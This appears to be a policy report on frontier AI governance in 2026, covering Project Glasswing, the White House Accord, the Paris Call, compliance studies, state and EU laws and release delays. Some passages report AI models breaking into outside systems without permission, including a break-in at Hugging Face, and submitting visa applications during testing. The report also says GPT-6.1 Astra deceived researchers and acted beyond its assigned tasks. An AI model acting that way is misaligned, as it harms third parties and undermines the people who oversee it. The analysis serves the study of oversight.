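Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Independent security firms did most of the checking on a sample of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious. About 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating.

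Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. By that date Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, about one in seven. Many reports were recent, and a fix took two weeks on average, so the share should have risen afterwards. Still, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A longer head start, or more money for repairs, may therefore help more than a longer list of members. Anthropic later set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

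The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had limited its "Mythos-like" GPT-5.6 to approved customers, but made it generally available on 9 July, about three months after Glasswing began.

The main objection is that private companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access. About 200 had access by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would eventually need such abilities. Firms with contacts at Anthropic had better odds than equally deserving firms without them.

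How much it matters that some firms are excluded depends on what the chosen firms do with the model. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox protect everyone who uses the browser, including people at companies Anthropic turned away, while a bank's repairs to its private systems mainly benefit the bank and its customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may also help them against rivals outside the programme. The fairest way to allocate the limited places would be to favour organisations whose repairs protect outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists proposed criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function, which could produce a similar result.

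On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to its strongest models for security work, a partial step towards published criteria. Individuals can apply for the lowest level with a photo ID and should hear back within two days. Penetration-testing firms and in-house attack teams can apply for the middle level, which covers up to 75 people. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. The criteria concern the applicant's work, evidence and security practices rather than citizenship.

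The highest level is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target response time. New applicants must show that the middle level doesn't cover their work, and running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level without having to show this.

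## Whether companies keep commitments that carry no penalty

Lutnick could restore his export controls if Anthropic broke the commitments it made to get Fable 5 back. Most safety commitments in the AI industry carry no such penalty. Companies make them in public, often beside a head of government, and face no fine for breaking them.

Signing a pledge, keeping it and changing behaviour because of it are three different things. Suppose three developers pledge to let outsiders test their models, and all three can later truthfully report that they complied. Ash has paid an outside laboratory for such tests since 2024 and carries on as before, so the pledge changes nothing. Beech hires its first outside tester, gives her one afternoon with a finished model and ignores her report. This meets the wording of the pledge but makes Beech hardly any safer. Cedar also hires testers, and it delays a launch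 by a month to fix a fault it would never have looked for otherwise.

A company's documents may show whether it met the exact terms of a promise. To learn whether the promise changed anything, a researcher has to estimate what the company would have done without it, for example by comparing signers with similar companies that didn't sign. That is hard with frontier developers because there are few of them and most sign most voluntary commitments.

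### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised four layers of control, according to the wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

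1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into systems on their own.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

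On paper, this goes further than the June order because it covers training. The clause about hacking followed several embarrassing disclosures. Mascellino noted that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

Warnings can also stall inside a company, a weakness the board committee addresses. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relayed a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Auditors who report directly to a board committee can pass on such warnings without going through executives.

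Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, and no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left open the possibility of Congress later turning the four layers into law.

A company that ignored the Accord would still annoy an administration that controls government contracts and export licences. Customers or investors could also sue it for deception, under laws that predate the Accord, if it falsely told them that an auditor had approved its controls.

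The board committee may also expose directors to lawsuits. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker linked to a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Directors with a safety committee are better protected against that charge. But if the committee receives an alarming audit and does nothing, they may be worse off than if they had never seen it. A company worried about this liability might therefore ask its auditor to put as little as possible in writing.

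### Deadlines, and who checks

The Accord had no deadlines until officials met the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post says the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

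An auditor who starts on 31 December may have no standards to audit against for a month. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Since the standards are internal, each company can write its own, so a company could set itself a low standard in January, pass an audit against it in March and be in full compliance.

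Still, the dates make compliance with the Accord much easier to check than it was in September. On 1 January, anyone can ask six companies to name their auditor, and a refusal would be informative.

The company chooses and pays that auditor, who reports to the company's own board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a similar arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, and the auditors knew that a second team might repeat their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories in that group cut their pollution.

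The problem may be milder in AI, because frontier developers and their likely auditors have bigger reputations to protect than most Gujarati factories. But the Accord includes none of the changes that worked in Gujarat. Repeat measurements would probably be the cheapest to add, and CAISI could carry them out on a sample of audits if it had the staff.

Officials have some oversight, which Trump assigned to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run its working group on the Accord. Another member, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. In October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during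 testing, the task force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated". They didn't say what would happen to a company that was late, and their first official meeting produced no new rules.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 15 October meeting started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window closes on 12 February 2027. Officials will have twelve days to check whether companies kept the January promises if they want to do so before recommending anything tougher.

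They may also struggle to tell what the Accord achieved. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. Like Ash, a company in this position can comply fully without doing anything new.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the Accord, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's list, published a day later in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies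 that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions.

In some respects the Paris signatories promised more than the Accord's signatories did. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter greatly because employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken a commitment.

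The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already does all its own testing could argue that it complies. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little of a developer in a country whose authorities have set none.

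The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it has no shared limits on risk. The text also varies slightly between versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The Call sets no deadlines for its signatories. The Accord does set dates for companies, but it doesn't require them to publish what their auditors find. Outsiders would need both deadlines and published findings to follow a company's progress.

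### How companies kept earlier promises

The Biden White House collected a similar set of commitments from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults. It scores all 16 companies that eventually signed, giving a point on each question only if the company had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

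The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, though most of them were the same large developers.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, with an average score of 17%. Together they earned 8 of a possible 48 points on the three questions about this commitment. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the Accord.

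A score of zero may overstate the problem, because the companies had promised to protect their parameters, not to publish how they did it. Security teams also have good reasons to keep those details private. But five companies published something useful about their protection, so security can't require complete secrecy. The low score is best read as a measure of how little outsiders can check.

The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an automated one for actions since the start of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year and Apple signed in July 2024. Companies may therefore have earned some points for work they began before signing. The researchers acknowledged that it is unclear whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done anyway, and recommended that signatories report what they did,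 perhaps six months after signing. For the Accord, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027.

After the Seoul summit of 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

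The researchers accept that such low scores may be natural in a young field. But they calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, so the typical framework could score three times as high without any new practices. The researchers all work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management and later signed the Paris Call, and a different group might have chosen more lenient criteria. The 54% figure depends less on the choice of criteria, because it compares companies with one another rather than with an ideal.

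These results measure two different things, whether companies keep their promises and how good those promises are. A company could keep every promise in a framework that scores 18%, so good compliance figures are reassuring only if the promises were worth making.

Companies have missed deadlines before, too. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August. No government penalised the delay, and 13 months later Musk signed the Accord at the White House.

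### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution. Members had to adopt it, but in its early years they assessed their own progress and faced no explicit sanction for failing.

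In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with chemical companies that had not joined. They took each plant's reported toxic releases for 1987 to 1996 from a federal register, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the result with the amount expected for a plant of that size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, probably because a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for the clean-up, and companies with poor records had the most to gain.

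By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's own factory, whereas toxic fumes mostly harm its neighbours. A voluntary standard may therefore work better when it helps a company avoid harm to itself.

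This suggests that AI developers will take more care to prevent theft of their parameters than to prevent harm their customers do to strangers. It is another reason to suspect that some of the zero scores for parameter security reflect secrecy more than neglect.

The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies' plants inspect and grade each site roughly every two years. The grades aren't public, but the chief executives of the other companies see them, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

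Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how one company resisted INPO's criticism. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its executives, and the company's top leaders soon left. Peer criticism led to major changes only after the regulator had shown that it would shut a reactor.

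American reactors then became much more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s. This improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and there were no non-members to compare with members. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker in design than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, though most people who have studied the industry think INPO helped.

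| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The company itself | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| Who sees the results | The company and its trade association | Chief executives across the industry | The company's own board committee |
| Cost of a bad result | No explicit sanction | Shame before peers, dearer insurance, the regulator's attention | None specified |
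| Regulator in the background | One that enforced pollution laws, not the codes | One that could close a plant | No federal safety regulator for AI models |

The Accord has an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years, but otherwise it looks more like the chemical programme than the nuclear one. Its biggest gap is that companies don't have to show their results to their peers. An executive can explain away a bad audit much more easily to her own board than to five rivals who know how the technology works.

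Copying INPO would be difficult, though. Most electric utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so a visiting engineer from another state did not work for a competitor. OpenAI would be much less willing to let Google's engineers inspect an unreleased model. The companies could instead agree on one auditor and share only its grades. They have already promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), they will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. The six chief executives could compare results at either the meetings or the Forum.

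Frontier developers share one motive with the nuclear operators. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead Congress to restrict all of them, so each has some reason to care how careful the others are. This motive is probably weaker than it was for the nuclear operators, because a developer that falls behind its rivals this year may not expect to still be in business when the restrictions come.

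### Giving a promise legal force

A legislature can make a company's promises enforceable without deciding which precautions it should take, by requiring the company to publish its own precautions and penalising it for failing to follow them. California did this with SB 53, which applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union wrote general duties into its AI Act and offered companies a voluntary Code of Practice as a way to meet them.

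| | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
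| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

Suppose a developer's framework requires two people to approve any access to a model's parameters, and a manager waives the rule to save time before a launch. In 2025 this would have embarrassed the company if it had come out, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can sue. The law also penalises false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report some kinds of danger. Without such reports, the attorney general would rarely learn of a waived rule.

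New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after lawmakers accepted changes that brought it close to California's law. Congress could still override both states' laws.

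Companies can choose whether to sign the European Code, but they must obey the AI Act either way. Signing the Code's safety chapter gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses must show this by other means. Any fine from the European Commission would be for breaking the Act, not the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

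Maximum fines can be much larger in Europe than in California. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer that would lose $100 million in sales by delaying a release for three weeks, has worldwide revenue of $10 billion and can avoid the delay by skipping a test it promised to run. The maximum Californian fine for a single violation is $1 million, or 1% of the sales Alder would keep. The maximum European fine is $300 million, or 3% of its revenue, so Alder would expect to lose money by skipping the test if it put the chance of paying the full fine above one in three.

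Fines of $1 million won't deter a frontier developer by themselves. The state laws probably work mainly through the other consequences of a lawsuit, such as bad publicity and court orders to hand over internal emails. A company planning to sell shares to the public has more reason than most to avoid these. The laws also let safety staff tell an executive in a hurry that breaking the framework is illegal, which they couldn't say before.

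### Would companies promise less?

The main objection to penalizing broken commitments is that companies will promise less. Their lawyers will review safety frameworks more closely, replacing "will" with "may" and numbers with vaguer terms. SB 53 seems especially open to this problem because it largely enforces whatever companies choose to write.

Meta's choices fit the objection. It signed the Accord, which has no penalties, and refused to sign the European Code, which is linked to large ones. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. That explanation is compatible with the objection, since a company would worry about legal uncertainty only if it might be taken to court.

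Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. Its original 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But it cited competition, saying that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That reason would have applied without any law, so the timing is weak evidence that SB 53 caused the change.

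A penalty can benefit the public even if it leads companies to promise less. Suppose a company promises ten precautions and, with no penalty, takes six of them. If a fine leads it to promise seven and take all seven, the public gains one precaution and knows which ones to expect. If the company promises only five, the public loses one even if it takes all five. Companies scored 53% on average on the 2023 commitments, so promises could shrink by almost half before the public was worse off. That estimate generously assumes that enforcement would be perfect and that the score reflected what companies really did.

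A count of precautions also doesn't show which ones were dropped. A lawyer will first strike out the promises that could be most expensive to keep, such as stopping a training run or withholding a finished model, and these may matter more than all the others combined. This is the strongest form of the objection, and California's law addresses only part of it. A large developer's framework must cover a list of topics, including how it protects model parameters and the risks of using its models internally. The developer can still weaken a promise, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

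European law goes further than California's because it requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks whatever their frameworks say. If a developer's framework promised almost nothing, California's attorney general would have little to enforce beyond the list of topics it must cover. The European Commission could treat the same framework as evidence that the developer was breaking the law.

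## Delay: how much time reviews and standards take

A promise to wait is one of the most expensive an AI company can make. A developer can hold back four different things, and each kind of delay burdens different people, though news reports tend to describe them all as "delaying a model".

| What waits | Who notices first | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General release | All customers | OpenAI drops a model it had planned for October |
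| Access for some customers | Those not on the approved list | GPT-5.6 reaches the public 13 days after its preview |
| Internal use | The developer's own researchers | Anthropic keeps new models out of some research for 14 days |
| Training of the next model | Hardly anyone outside the company | Anthropic starts a training run at least six weeks late |

A company can delay one of these without delaying the others. Officials asked OpenAI to limit which customers got GPT-5.6, so its own engineers could keep using the model while the public waited. A training delay is more likely to spread, because a model that starts late tends to finish late. (The suspension of Fable 5 in June was a withdrawal, since customers lost a model they already had.)

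The kind of delay that makes people safer depends on the danger. Holding back a release helps if criminals would misuse the model, but not if the model might misbehave inside the company or help build a more dangerous successor.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer will finish its own tests of a model on day 40 and could release it that day, but the government wants 30 days to review it. The delay then depends almost entirely on when the developer hands over the model.

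| Review starts | Review ends | Delay if testers find no fault | Delay if they report a fault on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | None | 15 days |
| Day 25 | Day 55 | 15 days | 30 days |
| Day 40 | Day 70 | 30 days | 45 days |

The last column assumes that the review finds a fault that takes 10 days to repair and 5 days to retest. The fault adds 15 days regardless of when the review began. The company would have needed the same 15 days if its own staff had found the fault at the end of their tests, so it would be misleading to count them as delay caused by the review.

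Testers can often save those days by reporting faults as they find them. If they report this fault on the tenth day of the review, the company can finish the repair and retest by the twenty-fifth, so the fault adds no delay, provided the other tests can continue in the meantime.

The drawback of starting on day 10 is that the model is still changing. Testers can measure the model's hacking ability before the developer finishes the filters, but they can't evaluate the filters until then. A sensible schedule would put capability tests early and safeguard tests late. If the testers then needed five days with the finished version, the review would delay release by five days instead of 30.

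An early start also creates a loophole, because a developer could start the clock with a weak version and release a much stronger one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) addresses this problem for internal use. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. Changing the parameters would change the fingerprint, so the developer couldn't quietly substitute another version.

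The proposal lets the company continue training during the wait. A ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the ban, which could make the next model's improvement larger and more sudden.

### The price of a day

As a rough estimate, if a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $50 billion by 5%, or $2.5 billion, each day of delay would cost about $6.8 million in sales. A 13-day delay would cost about $89 million, and a 30-day delay about $205 million.

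These sums are large, but $89 million is less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. The expected savings would cover that cost if the wait lowered the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.9 percentage points. The cost may be smaller than the lost sales, because the company avoids the expense of running the model for customers during the wait, and some customers will buy later. In a staggered release, the company may already be earning revenue from the first customers.

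Two things could make the cost much higher. First, customers may sign up with a rival while they wait. If customers worth 0.5% of the developer's revenue left for a year, it would lose $250 million, nearly three times the direct cost of the 13 days. Second, new models go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. If a model would be a company's best product for only 60 days and the next one arrives on schedule, a 30-day delay halves that time.

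This explains why companies fought over the length of the review window but could accept a short wait for GPT-5.6. It also suggests that officials who want cooperation should care more about when a review starts than how long it lasts.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

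OpenAI shelved its newest model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The persistence and the unauthorised behaviour probably had the same source. A model that keeps trying when something blocks it will finish more tasks, but it may also try to get around a deliberate restriction. Filtering customers' requests can't fix this, so the company may have to retrain the model, which usually takes longer than blocking one jailbreak.

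The length of the delay is uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, at most about seven weeks after it might have released GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 was mainly a repaired version of GPT-6.1, that gap is the delay. If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway, it skipped GPT-6.1 without delaying later models.

The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's own tests, not to a government request. Beaumont noted that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, when OpenAI had good reason to look careful. But the Wall Street Journal published the story first, so the company may not have chosen the date. Public relations also seems a weak explanation for giving up a major product, especially one that had failed such basic tests.

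OpenAI had been slowing down since the summer. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stronger safeguards by citing the July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's models and early evidence that Astra might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Pausing evaluation means the company learns less about what its models can do, but the break-in had happened during a test, so more testing in the same conditions could have caused another one.

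OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements slow releases.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published in September, that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced what his own company would do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described three measures that delay different things:

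- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first round of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training, while its pause in releases depends on the filters and has no fixed length. News reports sometimes confused the two. For example, the summary of Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release.

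Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could continue if the company isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

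Outsiders can't easily tell whether a postponed run would really have started in November. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but a schedule can be vague enough that nobody has to lie about it. The staff moves are better evidence that the company is giving something up, because those people can no longer work on making models more capable.

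Embedded evaluators may be able to provide better evidence. Anthropic has begun working with these outsiders, who have roughly the same access as employees. They could read the training plans that predate the decision and report whether the date changed.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. But Nolan reported that unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so investors may have been reacting to those.

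The 14-day wait covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so staff can use a new model for safety work from the first day. Because the wait starts after training, it is unclear whether researchers may use intermediate versions before then. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician, argued in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait Anthropic offered is far too short. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Even if this process took six more generations of Anthropic's models, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei himself wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend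 it.

### How much the training delay slows AI down

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explained that the estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters compare when AI reaches a given level of ability with and without a delay, and take the median across a wide range of assumptions.

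The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic's research continues during a delay, which makes up for much of the lost time. A training run postponed from November to January can use what the company's researchers learned in December, so it may produce a better model than it would have in November.

A wait before research use has a larger effect, because it slows the research itself and applies again to every new model. Lifland gave these median estimates for a wait that continues throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

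| Length of the wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate delays to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait delays ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

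In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days for each day of waiting, so at that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because a 14-day wait gains 2.6 days per day and the return seems to shrink as waits get longer.

These figures are far less certain than they look. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay. Moving more than 100 people away from building models could slow Anthropic for much longer than six weeks.

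The forecast also depends heavily on how quickly AI learns to judge which research is worth doing. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the group's model to test this. This version assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a good test score reflects real usefulness, because this is hard to measure and so hard to train for. It predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. With the faster improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes, it predicts June 2027. Since one assumption moves the date by 20 months, a difference of two or three days deserves little weight. The safer conclusion is that a single six-week training delay has a small effect if research continues at full speed.

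OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related proposal that has the same weakness. He suggested that developers agree not to push perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI better. Pachocki conceded that such a limit does not account for progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported the idea but preferred other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z, for instance, would predict ordinary text worse and look weaker than it was.

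Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecasters' estimate. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it, even if the delay postponed dangerous AI by only days.

The six-week delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its next model much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have without it. Postponing those capabilities was not the delay's main purpose. The forecasters' estimate doesn't measure the security benefit, and the best evidence for it would be an outside test of Anthropic's security in January.

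### What fixed deadlines do to reviewers

Companies want review deadlines so they can plan. The best evidence on how deadlines affect reviewers comes from American drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for deciding on applications, originally 12 months for ordinary drugs and 6 months for urgent ones, and approvals became much faster.

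*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the last two months before review deadlines. Drugs approved in those months had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They were also more likely to receive a severe safety warning after approval.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. Few drugs are withdrawn, and the range of uncertainty around the withdrawal figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. However, a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

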